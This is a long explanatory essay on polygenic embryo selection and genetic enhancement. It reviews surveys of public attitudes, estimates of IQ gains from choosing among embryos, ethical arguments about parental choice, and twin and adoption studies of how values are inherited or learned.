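Americans' support for editing a baby's genes depends heavily on the purpose. In Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* (2018), 72 percent of 2,537 adults approved of editing to treat a serious disease that the baby would have at birth, but only 19 percent thought it appropriate to edit genes to make the child more intelligent. Eighty percent thought editing for intelligence would take technology too far.

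Asking people what they would do themselves produces higher figures. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, asked 6,823 Americans how likely they would be to use one of three services to help a child get into a top-100 college. The services were embryo selection, gene editing and a course to prepare for the college admissions test. Participants had to assume that the service was free and would raise the child's chance of admission from 3 to 5 percent. Those asked about a genetic service also had to assume that it was safe and that they were already having IVF. On average, participants put their likelihood of using embryo selection at 43 percent, compared with 34 percent for editing and 69 percent for the course. Thirty-eight percent of those asked about embryo selection said they were more likely than not to use it.

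Graduates were more willing than other people to use embryo selection, at 48 percent against 40 percent, and people under 35 were more willing than older people. If 38 percent of adults have degrees and people act on their stated likelihoods, graduates would make up about 42 percent of users, so the difference in attitude between graduates and others would not skew the group much by itself. The cost, which the researchers told participants to ignore, would probably skew it far more.

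Meyer's team also tested social pressure by telling some participants that nine in ten comparable people used the service and others that one in ten did. The higher number raised willingness to select embryos by 5 percentage points. The effect is small, but it came from one sentence in a questionnaire, and parents would hear the same message for years from friends and advertisers. Attitudes to IVF also changed quickly. Meyer and colleagues report that most Americans objected to it in a 1969 poll, while over 60 percent supported it in 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby.

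In *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,427 Americans about 24 conditions and traits. Seventy-two percent approved of polygenic screening in general, but only 37 percent approved of it for intelligence, and another 23 percent were unsure. Skin colour had the lowest approval of any physical trait, at 19 percent. Thirty percent said they would probably or definitely consider having IVF just to get the screening. Those at least slightly interested would pay a median of $1,000 for the screening if someone else had paid for the IVF. That is about a sixth of Nucleus's launch price.

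The newest evidence suggests that people who would rather not have the information use it once they have it. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, divided 1,467 Americans into two groups. In one group, 79 percent said they would test embryos for heart disease, 65 percent for low IQ, 58 percent for antisocial behaviour and 55 percent for vision impairment. The other group saw the genetic risks of pairs of embryos and had to pick one from each pair. An above-average risk made an embryo less likely to be chosen, by 40 percentage points for heart disease, 36 for antisocial behaviour, 32 for low IQ and only 19 for vision impairment, although vision impairment is a medical condition.

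The pattern was the same among 623 Chinese participants. A raised risk reduced an embryo's chances by an average of 34.1 points in the United States and 41.1 in China across the two non-medical traits, according to La Nueva España's *¿Elegir embriones por su inteligencia?* (2026). This weakens any policy that relies on parents' reluctance to ask for the information, because a company could include it in a standard report.

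These choices were hypothetical, and the researchers presented a low-IQ risk as clearly as a heart-disease risk, which makes the prediction of low IQ look better than it is. The University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, the press release for the study, notes that earlier surveys asked about choosing high IQ, while this one asked about avoiding low IQ. The difference in wording may explain much of the higher acceptance. Many parents who would avoid a likely learning difficulty may have no interest in making a bright child slightly brighter.

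High approval may also reflect a first reaction. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* warns that survey answers may differ from what people would say after weighing everything. Furrer's group found some evidence for this in a smaller sample of 192 people. Those who read about possible harms before giving their opinion approved less and were more uncertain, though disapproval rose only slightly.

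Religion divides opinion on genetic enhancement as it does on uploading. The Pew researchers found that highly religious Americans were much less accepting of gene editing. In *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia*, a survey of Muslim undergraduates, about 55 percent rejected polygenic embryo screening and 20.5 percent accepted it. One student who objected wrote that Allah had made everyone for a reason.

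The religious gap would matter less for embryo selection than for uploading if many ordinary families took part. Suppose a value has a correlation of 0.2 with willingness to use the technology. If the most willing 30 percent of people used embryo selection, their average on that value would differ from the population average by 0.23 standard deviations, using the same formula as for employers' choice of uploads. If one person in ten thousand volunteered for a fatal scan, the difference would be 0.79. But if only one family in a thousand used embryo selection, the difference would be 0.67, so its users would be much more representative than upload volunteers only if it became common.

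### How much the best of ten embryos would gain

Selecting embryos with a polygenic score that explains 12 percent of the variance in intelligence cannot produce a large gain. Across the whole population, the score's predictions have a standard deviation of √0.12, or about 0.35 of the trait's own standard deviation. Embryos from the same couple differ less because they inherit their DNA from the same two parents. Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, explains in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that siblings have half the genetic variance of unrelated people. The predictions for one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of √(0.12/2), or about 0.245 of the trait's standard deviation.

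If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above their mean. The expected gain is therefore

gain = 1.54 × √(R²/2)

standard deviations, where R² is the share of the differences that the score explains. With R² at 0.12, the gain is 0.38 standard deviations, or 5.7 IQ points, since IQ tests set one standard deviation at 15 points.

The comparison here is between the best embryo and a random one from the same batch. Turley and colleagues (2021) argue that customers should want this comparison, while comparing the highest-scoring embryo with the lowest makes the service look much more effective. For ten embryos, the gap between the highest and lowest would be more than 11 points, twice the gain over a random one.

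The table gives the gain in standard deviations for scores of different strengths and different numbers of embryos.

| Share of differences the score explains | Best of 2 embryos | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 5 percent | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 12 percent | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 16.4 percent | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

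The 12 percent figure is close to the best earlier published scores, which explained up to 11 percent of the differences in cognitive ability among unrelated people, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*. A newer score explains 16.4 percent, according to the preprint *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, and would raise the gain from ten embryos to 6.6 points. Even much better data would not raise the gain enormously. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern estimated that the common variants researchers then measured could explain at least a third of the differences in test scores, and calculated an upper limit of about 9 points for the best of ten embryos.

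The 1 percent row is a generous guess for personality, which is closer to a person's values than intelligence is. Scores for most traits are weak. In a study of 813 traits in the UK Biobank, the scores explained 1.6 percent of the differences on average, according to *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*. With a 1 percent score, parents who wanted an agreeable child and chose the best of ten embryos would move the child's expected agreeableness from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, which they would probably not notice.

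These are upper estimates, because a score's predictions among strangers partly reflect family wealth and schooling, which siblings share. According to a forum summary of the sibling-pair paper, about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. If a difference in score between siblings predicts only half as much as the same difference between strangers, 5.7 points falls to about 2.8. The new intelligence score kept about 88 percent of its predictive strength in 4,642 pairs of siblings, so its 6.6 points would fall only to about 5.8.

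A couple's best embryo will also often fail to produce a baby. If each transfer has a 50% chance of producing a baby and the couple transfer their embryos in order from best to worst, the average gain falls from 5.7 points to 4.1. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos. Choosing on several traits at once also reduces the gain on each. A couple who gave equal weight to four unrelated traits, each with an equally good score, would get about half the gain on each that they would get by choosing on it alone.

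Embryos can differ little in their polygenic scores. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, compared the embryo that a score would pick with the one that an embryologist would pick on appearance. The two typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in their score ranking.

Selecting for intelligence might also shift traits that correlate with it, possibly including political beliefs. Edwards (2024) examined the genetic link between cognitive ability and political beliefs by comparing members of the same family.

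If every American family using IVF had used the 12 percent score to select the best of ten embryos, the average IQ of all babies born in 2023 would have risen by about 0.15 points. The selected children would make up 2.6 percent of that year's births but about 7 percent of those with an IQ above 145, assuming that IQ still follows a bell curve at that level.

Meyer's group warns that the gains could also build up over generations. If one family line selected embryos in every generation but always married people from families that did not, each child would inherit half the accumulated advantage and gain another 5.7 points from selection, so the advantage would level off at about 11 points. If families who selected embryos married only one another, it would grow by 5.7 points per generation, reaching 17 after three, as long as the score kept working. College graduates already tend to marry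 one another, so the real outcome would probably fall between the two.

### Whether parents should be free to choose

Parents' freedom to choose would help preserve the variety of human values only if parents wanted different things and could act on those wishes. In *The principle of genomic liberty*, Benson-Tilsen argues that parents should have a right to choose their children's genomes, much as Americans have a right to free speech, and that the state should interfere only in exceptional cases.

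His exceptions include choices that are clearly very unsafe and those that would remove a core part of human nature, such as empathy or moral conscience. He would let the state ban parents from making a child so disagreeable and unreliable that psychopathy was likely, but would let parents choose a milder version of that personality, since it might go with creative genius. The state could also forbid choices that left a child unable to tell others what he or she was thinking, including making the child extremely obedient. He argues that society will learn which choices were mistakes by listening to the children once they grow up.

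The most important part of his proposal for breadth is a strong right for parents to pass on their own traits. Deaf parents could choose a deaf child, and religious or politically conservative parents could choose traits that would predispose a child to be like them. He also gives especially strong protection to parents who want no genetic intervention. He fears that without these rights, laws might gradually eliminate groups that most people did not want their children to belong to.

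Benson-Tilsen cautions that he knows almost nothing about law. A larger limitation is that his principle protects parents from the state but only weakly from social pressure. It also doesn't ensure that they can afford IVF or that a polygenic score will work for their ancestry. A deaf couple who could legally choose to have a deaf child might still be the only deaf couple in their town, with no local school that teaches sign language.

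The Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in a 2001 article that parents have a moral reason, not just permission, to select the child likely to have the best life. He asks readers to imagine two embryos that are alike except that one has a predisposition to asthma. Most people would choose the one without it. Savulescu applies the same reasoning to intelligence, because it helps people in almost any life they might want. He thinks the reasoning holds even if the result is more inequality, but he would only persuade parents to select this way, not force them.

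Benson-Tilsen agrees with Savulescu about the moral reason but opposes making it a legal duty, because people disagree about what a good life is. That disagreement also creates a difficulty for Savulescu. Avoiding asthma is easy to defend to almost anyone, but parents from a farming community might reasonably prefer a child likely to stay nearby over a cleverer one likely to leave. Under Savulescu's principle, conscientious parents should all try to choose the same child if there is one best child, but they may choose nearly anything they sincerely think good if the best child depends on their own values.

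The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to this kind of choice in *The Future of Human Nature* (published in German in 2001). He argued that a teenager can dispute how her parents raised her and reject what they wanted, but she cannot argue with a decision they made about her genes before she existed. If she knows they designed her to be ambitious, she may no longer feel that she is the sole author of her own life, and the relationship between designer and designed can never become equal. Habermas accepted intervention against serious disease, where parents can safely assume the child would agree.

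Gregg (2022), in *Should We Modify Future Persons — and Our Entire Species — Genetically?*, starts from a similar inequality, noting that an embryo cannot veto a modification and that the person it becomes can only accept what others have done. But he does not conclude that people have a right to be free of all genetic editing. Preventing a severe disability may protect a person's ability to make her own decisions, so he would permit editing for therapy but not for parents' other preferences.

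Habermas's objection fits editing better than embryo selection. A girl whose parents edited her embryo can say that they changed her, but one whose parents selected her embryo can't, because a different choice would have produced a brother or sister instead. It also seems odd to say that parents wrote a child's life by raising her expected agreeableness four percentiles, though a determined effort with hundreds of edits might come close to writing it.

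But parents could impose expectations even if choosing an embryo by its score had no effect on the child. A father who has paid $31,000 for an intelligent daughter may take an ordinary school report as a sign that he didn't get what he paid for, and she may learn what he paid and why. This part of Habermas's worry applies even if the technology doesn't work, and more accurate scores might make the problem worse by giving parents more confidence.

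### Whether parents would choose alike

Free choice would preserve little variety if most parents chose the same traits. In South Korea from the 1980s, many parents used ultrasound and abortion to avoid having daughters, though no official told them to, and by 1990 about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls. The ratio returned to normal by the late 2000s, as attitudes to daughters changed. Critics similarly object to embryo testing for sex, which *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* describes as potentially reinforcing discrimination against females.

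Competition between parents could produce the same result for intelligence. Benson-Tilsen notes that if everyone's child became taller, nobody would gain an advantage and everyone would be less healthy. Each couple might still want a tall son. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses screening companies of pressing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. However, in the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ. He has a commercial interest in this answer, but it is consistent with the surveys, in which people cared at least as much about heart disease as about intelligence.

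Benson-Tilsen argues that selecting embryos by score could reduce variety, whatever parents intended. Scores rest on averages over very large groups, so they miss rare combinations of variants that make someone odd in a valuable way, and selection could remove those combinations one variant at a time. Using a single intelligence score might also favour one kind of thinking and leave fewer people who could solve problems that require another. He gives the example of Holstein dairy cattle, which number in the many millions but, because of intensive breeding, have only the genetic variety of a population of fewer than a hundred.

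One generation of embryo selection would come nowhere near this. Even if every couple in the world chose the best of ten embryos for intelligence using the 12 percent score, the standard deviation of IQ would fall only from 15 points to about 14.7. Score differences among a couple's embryos account for only 6 percent of the total variance in IQ, and choosing the highest removes about two-thirds of that. For a personality trait with a 1 percent score, the standard deviation would fall by about a sixth of one percent. The population would be slightly more intelligent on average and almost as varied as before.

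That calculation does not apply to selection over many laboratory generations or to chromosome selection. Benson-Tilsen warns that widespread chromosome selection could use up the variation between chromosomes in a single generation and leave children sharing a small set of genomes. Parents could still want different traits, but those who wanted the highest intelligence and used the same score might have very similar children.

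Benson-Tilsen, Anomaly, Savulescu and others who favour parental choice tend to prefer social norms to legal limits when individual choices together create a shared problem. Norms helped end sex selection in South Korea, but the change took about two decades. Mistakes in selecting for intelligence could take longer to detect, since parents would have to wait for their children to grow up.

### Separate families or one programme

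*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a 2026 essay by the LessWrong author kh, makes the strongest claim that power would be spread widely. kh argues that concentration of power would be a smaller problem with enhanced humans than with AI, since no organisation would control them. They would grow up in different families and schools and belong to different communities and nations. They would also need the same air, food and laws as everyone else, which would make it harder for them to create a world that ordinary people could not live in.

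A commenter on the essay adds that such a society could cope if about 1 percent of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the other 99 percent could deal with them. This relies on the enhanced people having different flaws. The commenter would be comfortable handing the future to about ten of their own enhanced clones, but suggests editing each clone's genome in different places so that they would not all go wrong in the same way.

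kh was replying to Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who thinks that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. Millidge imagines a much more centralised way of producing them. An organisation would pick a seed population and use its cells to make millions or billions of embryos, with eggs and sperm grown in the laboratory. It would edit the embryos, combine and select them until only the highest-scoring remained, then grow those to term in artificial wombs.

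He assumes a cost of about $100,000 per child, roughly the present price of IVF and a surrogate. At that price, a trillion dollars, about what he thinks the industry spends on AI data centres, would produce ten million children a year. That is about as many as are born in China each year, and a hundred times the number of American IVF babies in 2023. Once they grew up, the enhanced people could spend their earnings on producing more.

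The price seems too low because it covers birth but not the food, housing and schooling that Millidge says the organisation would also have to provide. Raising a child in a middle-income American family costs about $300,000, so each annual group of ten million would cost another $3 trillion over the following seventeen years. The organisation might raise them more cheaply in large institutions, but that would clearly be worse for the children.

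Scientists have made working eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not in humans, and Millidge knows of no animal that has developed from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb. He estimates that large-scale production is 15 to 30 years away, and that the first children would need about 20 more years to make a real difference to science. He offers the scenario mainly to argue against the whole strategy.

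Even so, it shows how much kh's argument depends on parents remaining in charge. After twenty years, Millidge's programme would have produced 200 million people, only about 2 percent of the world's population. If their average intelligence were three standard deviations above today's, which is modest by his standards, about 32 million of them would have an IQ above 160, compared with about a quarter of a million people in the rest of the world. The programme would have supplied 99 percent of the people at that level. Extrapolating the bell curve this far is risky, but the share would remain very high even if the estimate for the rest of the world were ten times too low.

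The values of most exceptionally able people would therefore depend on how one organisation had raised them. If the same number of enhanced children grew up in 200 million separate homes, their genetic advantage could be the same, but their parents would pass on very different religions and political loyalties. Many of the children would probably reject their parents' views, but the views they rejected would differ from family to family.

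The choice of founders would matter less than one might expect. Ten unrelated founders would carry about 95 percent of the ordinary genetic variety, as geneticists usually measure it, but they would have an 82 percent chance of lacking any particular variant found on 1 percent of chromosomes. For a hundred founders, that chance would be 13 percent. But intense selection would discard much of the variety, and a flaw in the organisation's score could affect every child. If the score accidentally favoured people who were good at tests and indifferent to others, the organisation would produce ten million such people a year. Separate families would suffer less from this problem if they used different scores.

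Most American customers for embryo screening choose among a few companies, and much of the research behind the companies' genetic scores relies on the UK Biobank. If one company came to dominate the market, millions of parents choosing independently could unknowingly make the same mistake when choosing embryos. Their children's different upbringings would affect their values more than selection on a weak personality score would, but might not fully offset selection on a strong one. Governments could reduce the risk of shared mistakes by requiring companies to publish how their scores affect a wide range of traits, and by funding scores built from different populations.

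Artificial wombs and laboratory-made eggs would not necessarily lead to Millidge's outcome, because they could also allow infertile couples and single people to have children and raise them at home. Breadth depends on whether laboratories sell their services to parents or produce children for an employer or a state. Cheaper enhancement would probably help families in general, and by kh's reasoning a slow change would give governments time to make rules. But a government that wanted a generation of loyal scientists might be the first to use the technology on a large scale.

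Benson-Tilsen's principle of genomic liberty would not protect such a programme, because he applies it only to human parents. He says that international bodies could restrict states' use of the technology as much as they liked, for instance to prevent the creation of "supersoldiers". An organisation could try to avoid such restrictions by recruiting employees as legal parents, each signing for hundreds of children. A workable law would therefore need to limit how many enhanced children one person could have, or require that the people who choose a child's genome raise the child.

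## Where a genetically enhanced child's values would come from

If the people who choose a child's genome also have to raise the child, enhanced children will grow up in many different homes. That would protect the variety of human values only if homes do much to shape them. Supporters of genetic enhancement generally assume that an enhanced child would come to care about things in the same way as any other child. In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, kh argues for this by claiming that an entity's values change gradually as its make-up changes, so somewhat altered people who grew up in somewhat altered societies should have values about as good as those people have now.

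Nobody can yet study where enhanced children get their values, but psychologists have spent decades measuring how ordinary children acquire theirs. Their results suggest that parents shape their children's values less than most people suppose, and that genes matter more.

### How twin and adoption studies separate genes from upbringing

Parents give a child both genes and a home, so the resemblance between parents and children does not show which is responsible. Twin studies address this by comparing identical twins, who have nearly the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in some trait, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

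Let A be the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, C the share that goes with the environment twins have in common, and E the share that goes with everything else. The correlation between identical twins should then be A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins should be ½A + C. Rearranging gives

A = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

C = 2 × r_fraternal − r_identical

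E = 1 − r_identical

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, used a version of this method on 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. The children read short descriptions of people, such as someone who always tries to be polite, and rated how much they were like each one. For conformity, the correlation was 0.40 between identical twins and 0.22 between fraternal twins of the same sex. By the formulas, genes account for 36 percent of the variation in conformity, the shared environment for 4 percent and everything else for 60 percent.

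"Everything else" includes whatever makes twins in one family differ, such as an illness or a chance friendship. It also includes error from careless answers, which can make it look much larger than it is. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, describe an earlier study that corrected for error by combining people's own answers with ratings by others who knew them. The study measured right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for collective security and established conventions over social change. After the correction, identical twins' authoritarianism correlated at 0.88, which leaves only 12 percent of the variation for everything else.

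The method assumes that parents, teachers and friends do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If they do, the formulas overstate the role of genes. People also tend to marry those who think as they do, which causes the opposite error. One meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. When partners are alike partly for genetic reasons, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant DNA, and the formulas count some of this genetic similarity as an effect of the home.

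Twin studies alone cannot show whether the shared environment's effect comes from parents or from something else both twins encounter, such as a school. Researchers can learn more by also questioning the parents, as the German team did, or by studying adopted children, who get their genes from one couple and their upbringing from another. Unless the agency matched the child to the family, any resemblance between the child's values and the adoptive parents' must come from the upbringing. But agencies screen adoptive parents, so adoption studies include few very poor or chaotic homes and may understate how much a home can matter.

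### What heritability does not mean

Heritability, the A in the formulas, describes differences between people in one population at one time. Even if honesty were 40 percent heritable, it would make no sense to say that two-fifths of a particular woman's honesty came from her genes.

A heritable trait can also shift a great deal without any genetic change. Height is about 80 percent heritable in rich countries, yet South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, mainly because of better food and health.

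More importantly for values, a twin study cannot detect an influence that every family shares. Almost every child in a Finnish-speaking town learns Finnish from other people, but a twin study there would find no family effect on which language a child spoke, because the families did not differ. Similarly, all the German twins presumably learned that stealing is wrong. That lesson could be the main reason they do not steal, but it would contribute nothing to A, C or E.

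Comparing only people in one country also leaves out differences between countries. In the World Values Survey, 26 percent of the variation in answers to religious questions lies between countries. If genes accounted for 40 percent of the differences within every country and none of the differences between countries, they would account for about 30 percent of the differences across the world (0.4 × 0.74).

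Finally, genes often affect values through experience. A restless boy may seek out adventurous friends, who then teach him to prize adventure. His identical twin probably does the same, so researchers who compare twins will attribute the friends' influence to genes. Some of the influence they call genetic therefore comes from learning that a child's temperament made likely.

### What the studies have found about values

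The German researchers also collected answers from 388 mothers and 249 fathers. Averaged over eight of Schwartz's values, genes accounted for 26 percent of the differences between the children. The parents' own values, acting through upbringing, accounted for about 1 percent. Other influences that twins shared, perhaps including friends, accounted for 7 percent, and the remaining 65 percent was specific to each child. Correcting for unreliable answers raised the genetic share to 37 percent and lowered the individual share to 50 percent, but the parents' share stayed at 1 percent. Genes accounted for 47 percent of the differences in how much children valued achievement, but none in how much they valued security.

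The 1 percent measures only how much parents who rank a value highly cause their children to do the same. A domineering father might make one daughter obedient and the other rebellious, and the analysis would count both effects as individual. Kandler and his colleagues also point out that parents choose surroundings that suit their own values, such as a traditional neighbourhood, which may influence the children.

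*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews all the published twin studies of values. In most of them, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 percent. This range leaves out estimates too small or uncertain to reach significance, so it probably makes values look somewhat more heritable than they are. The shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and individual experience contributed to every value.

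Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2014) combined nine studies covering more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies. On average, genes accounted for about 40 percent of the differences in political attitudes, the shared environment for 18 percent and everything else for 42 percent. Genes appeared to matter for every measure of ideology except questions that used the words "Left–Right". The researchers also searched the genomes of several thousand people but found no single variant with a reliable effect, so any genetic influence must come from many small effects, as it does for intelligence.

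Upbringing may matter most while a child still lives at home. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a study of twins aged 9 to 75 in which genetic influence on conservatism appeared only after the age of 20. Laura Koenig and colleagues (2005) asked 273 pairs of American male twins, mostly in their thirties, how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for 12 percent of the differences in how religious the twins remembered being and 44 percent of the differences in how religious they were as adults. The share explained by the environment the twins had in common fell from 56 to 18 percent.

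| What researchers measured | Who took part | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight values | German twins aged 7–11 | 26% | 8% | 65% |
| Political attitudes | Adult twins in five democracies | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Religiousness while growing up | American men, from memory | 12% | 56% | 32% |
| Religiousness now | The same men | 44% | 18% | 38% |

The pattern with age is not certain. Kandler and colleagues predicted that genes would matter more for authoritarianism at 27 than at 15, but their study of 1,440 German twin families found no significant increase. Their questionnaire had only four items on authoritarianism and was not very reliable, so it could have missed a modest change. They also found that parents influenced their children's authoritarianism beyond the genes they passed on, which suggests that upbringing matters more for some attitudes than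 the 1 percent figure implies. They found no such parental influence on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others.

### How alike parents and their grown children are

Parents' and young children's priorities are only slightly similar. In the German study of children, the correlation between one parent's rating of a value and the child's averaged about 0.12. If a mother values self-direction more than the average parent does, the chance that her child also values it more than the average child does is about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent if their ratings were unrelated.

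Genes could account for nearly all of this small resemblance. A child gets half of each parent's genes, so if genes account for 26 percent of the differences between people in a trait, the correlation between parent and child should be about 0.13 even if upbringing has no effect.

This matters for the stronger methods of enhancement. A couple who choose among their own embryos will have a child as closely related to them as any other child they might have. But a child whose genome came largely from other people's chromosomes would be much less genetically similar to the couple. If the German figures apply, that child's priorities would be hardly closer to theirs than those of a stranger from the same country.

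Parents and children agree more about politics and about other social groups. Juliane Degner and Jonas Dalege (2013) combined 131 studies of more than 45,000 parent-child pairs and found an average correlation of about 0.29 between parents' and children's attitudes to other social groups. With that correlation, a parent and child would both be above average or both below it about 59 percent of the time. Most of the children in these studies had not yet left home.

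The best evidence on grown children comes from *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* (Willoughby, Giannelis and colleagues, 2021), which compared 394 adoptive and biological families with sons and daughters over 30. For most of the seven attitudes it measured, both parents influenced their children through genes and in other ways. The effect of genes was largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the effect of upbringing was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism. Upbringing still made a difference long after these adults had left home, although some twin research had suggested that parents' influence mostly disappears once children leave.

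*Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting* found a similar mixture in Sweden. Adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference to adoptees whose biological mothers did not vote, so a home may matter most for children with the least inborn inclination to vote.

Surveys that compare only the labels of parents and children find much more agreement. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 82 percent of Protestant parents had a teenager who also identified as Protestant, and 81 percent of Catholic parents had a teenager who identified as Catholic. Genes may affect how devout someone is, but they can hardly determine whether a child is Catholic or Lutheran, so this agreement probably comes from parents and churches. The teenagers still lived at home, though, and many Americans change or leave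 their religion between 18 and 29.

The same survey found that more than 80 percent of parents who leaned towards either main party had a teenager who leaned the same way. However, PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children* describes research by Hatemi that suggests otherwise. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. With two parties of equal size, half of all parents and children would match by chance, and a teenager can share a party with her father while disagreeing with him about abortion or taxes. Hatemi's data also came mainly from the 1970s, 1980s and 2000s, before American politics became as divided as it is now.

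### How a whole society's values change

A society can keep its values for a long time even if individual parents pass on little, because children also learn from schools, friends, laws and stories. Those values can change as young people with different values gradually replace their elders, or as adults change their minds.

Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) compared these possibilities using the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. If people change their minds, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, because the second reflects any change since the first. If people have settled views but answer a little differently from day to day, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Across 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour, the answers fitted settled views better.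 Most apparent changes were temporary or measurement errors. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, for public behaviour and on high-profile issues.

A study that follows people for only four years can miss slow changes, and some views shift faster than generations replace one another. According to Gallup, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 70 percent in 2021. If adult life lasts about sixty years, roughly 42 percent of adults are replaced over those 25 years. Even if every new adult had supported same-sex marriage and the people who died had held typical views for their time, support would have risen by only about 30 points, so millions of people must have changed their minds.

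These findings suggest that an enhanced child's values would depend heavily on the culture around her in her teens and twenties. A child selected as an embryo in 2026 will probably form many of her lasting attitudes in the 2040s. Her parents will influence these attitudes somewhat, but they cannot choose what her friends will think.

A child's values will also depend on where she lives. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries and found that values had diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes had similar values throughout the period surveyed, but geography became more important, with neighbouring countries growing more alike while values diverged worldwide. Enhanced children in Denmark and Pakistan would therefore probably disagree about more than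 their grandparents would have, whatever their genes.

### Whether morals come from culture and language

Millidge argues that the abstract morals we most want to preserve are primarily cultural. He accepts that they depend partly on inborn drives, but he thinks people acquire them mainly through language and teaching, and that following many moral rules means resisting our drives. He thinks societies developed these rules because people who live together need to cooperate.

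The speed of moral change supports him. Most people in Britain today are horrified by slavery, which their ancestors ten generations ago largely accepted, and genes cannot have changed enough since to explain the shift. The divergence between countries since 1981 has been even faster.

Twin studies suggest that genes influence moral traits. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour*, a study of South Korean twins, cites research in which genes account for about half of the differences between adults in altruism, empathy and social responsibility. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* distinguishes a motive to be principled from an opportunistic one, and finds a genetic influence on each. These findings could still fit his view, because genes could affect how strongly a person takes up morality while culture supplies its content. A girl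 born with unusual empathy might become a missionary in one century and an animal-rights campaigner in another.

If Millidge is right about where moral content comes from, enhanced children would get most of their morals from upbringing. That would help people who hope to pass their morals on, but it would limit what they could achieve by selecting embryos for good character. Other learners might also pick up the same morals from the same culture. Millidge points out that language models, AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text, already have a strong grasp of contemporary morality. If learning from human language is enough, enhanced children would not be the only ones who could acquire human values.

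It matters a great deal whether someone cares about a moral rule or only knows it. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to Dutch offenders with psychopathy, to other offenders and to people without criminal records, and all three groups judged them in much the same way. The psychopathic offenders had evidently learned the rules as well as anyone, but knowing them had not stopped them from harming people. Similarly, a language model's good answers to moral questions are evidence that it knows the rules, but they don't show what it would do when following a rule was inconvenient.

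Most children come to care about the morals they are taught as well as know them, probably because they are born with a capacity for affection and guilt and a wish for approval. An ordinary embryo selected for intelligence would almost certainly have this capacity too. Culture may therefore be enough to teach a moral code to any able learner, but enough to make someone live by it only if the learner already has something like human feelings. This would give enhanced children an advantage as carriers of human morals over learners without such feelings, though not over other people. Nobody knows how much of this emotional capacity another kind of learner would need, or whether training could supply it.

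### How selecting for intelligence could move values

Selecting for one trait can also shift others that share some of the same genes. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) found that people's polygenic scores for neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress, were related to their overall pattern of values on Schwartz's questionnaire. Parents who selected for a calm child might therefore also slightly change that child's values.

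Intelligence may have a similar effect. Edwards and his colleagues studied more than 300 biological and adoptive families and found that the sibling with higher measured intelligence tended to be more socially liberal and less authoritarian. Polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment gave similar results within families. Siblings have largely the same upbringing, so the difference probably comes from intelligence itself or something closely tied to it, such as going to university.

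Geneticists can estimate how far selection would move a second trait:

shift in the value = g × (h_v / h_i) × gain in intelligence

Here g is the genetic correlation between intelligence and the value, h_v and h_i are the square roots of their heritabilities, and both the shift and the gain are in standard deviations. If g is 0.2, the value is 40 percent heritable and intelligence is 50 percent heritable, the 5.7 IQ points that a couple might gain from choosing the best of ten embryos would move the value by about 0.07 standard deviations, too little for anyone to notice. A gain of 50 points would move it by about 0.6, so the average enhanced person would hold that value more strongly than about 72 percent of people do today.

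The value of g is a guess, and the formula assumes that relationships measured among ordinary people hold far outside the ordinary range. Still, the formula limits kh's argument. Values may well change gradually with a mind's make-up, but a large enough change in the mind would noticeably change its values.

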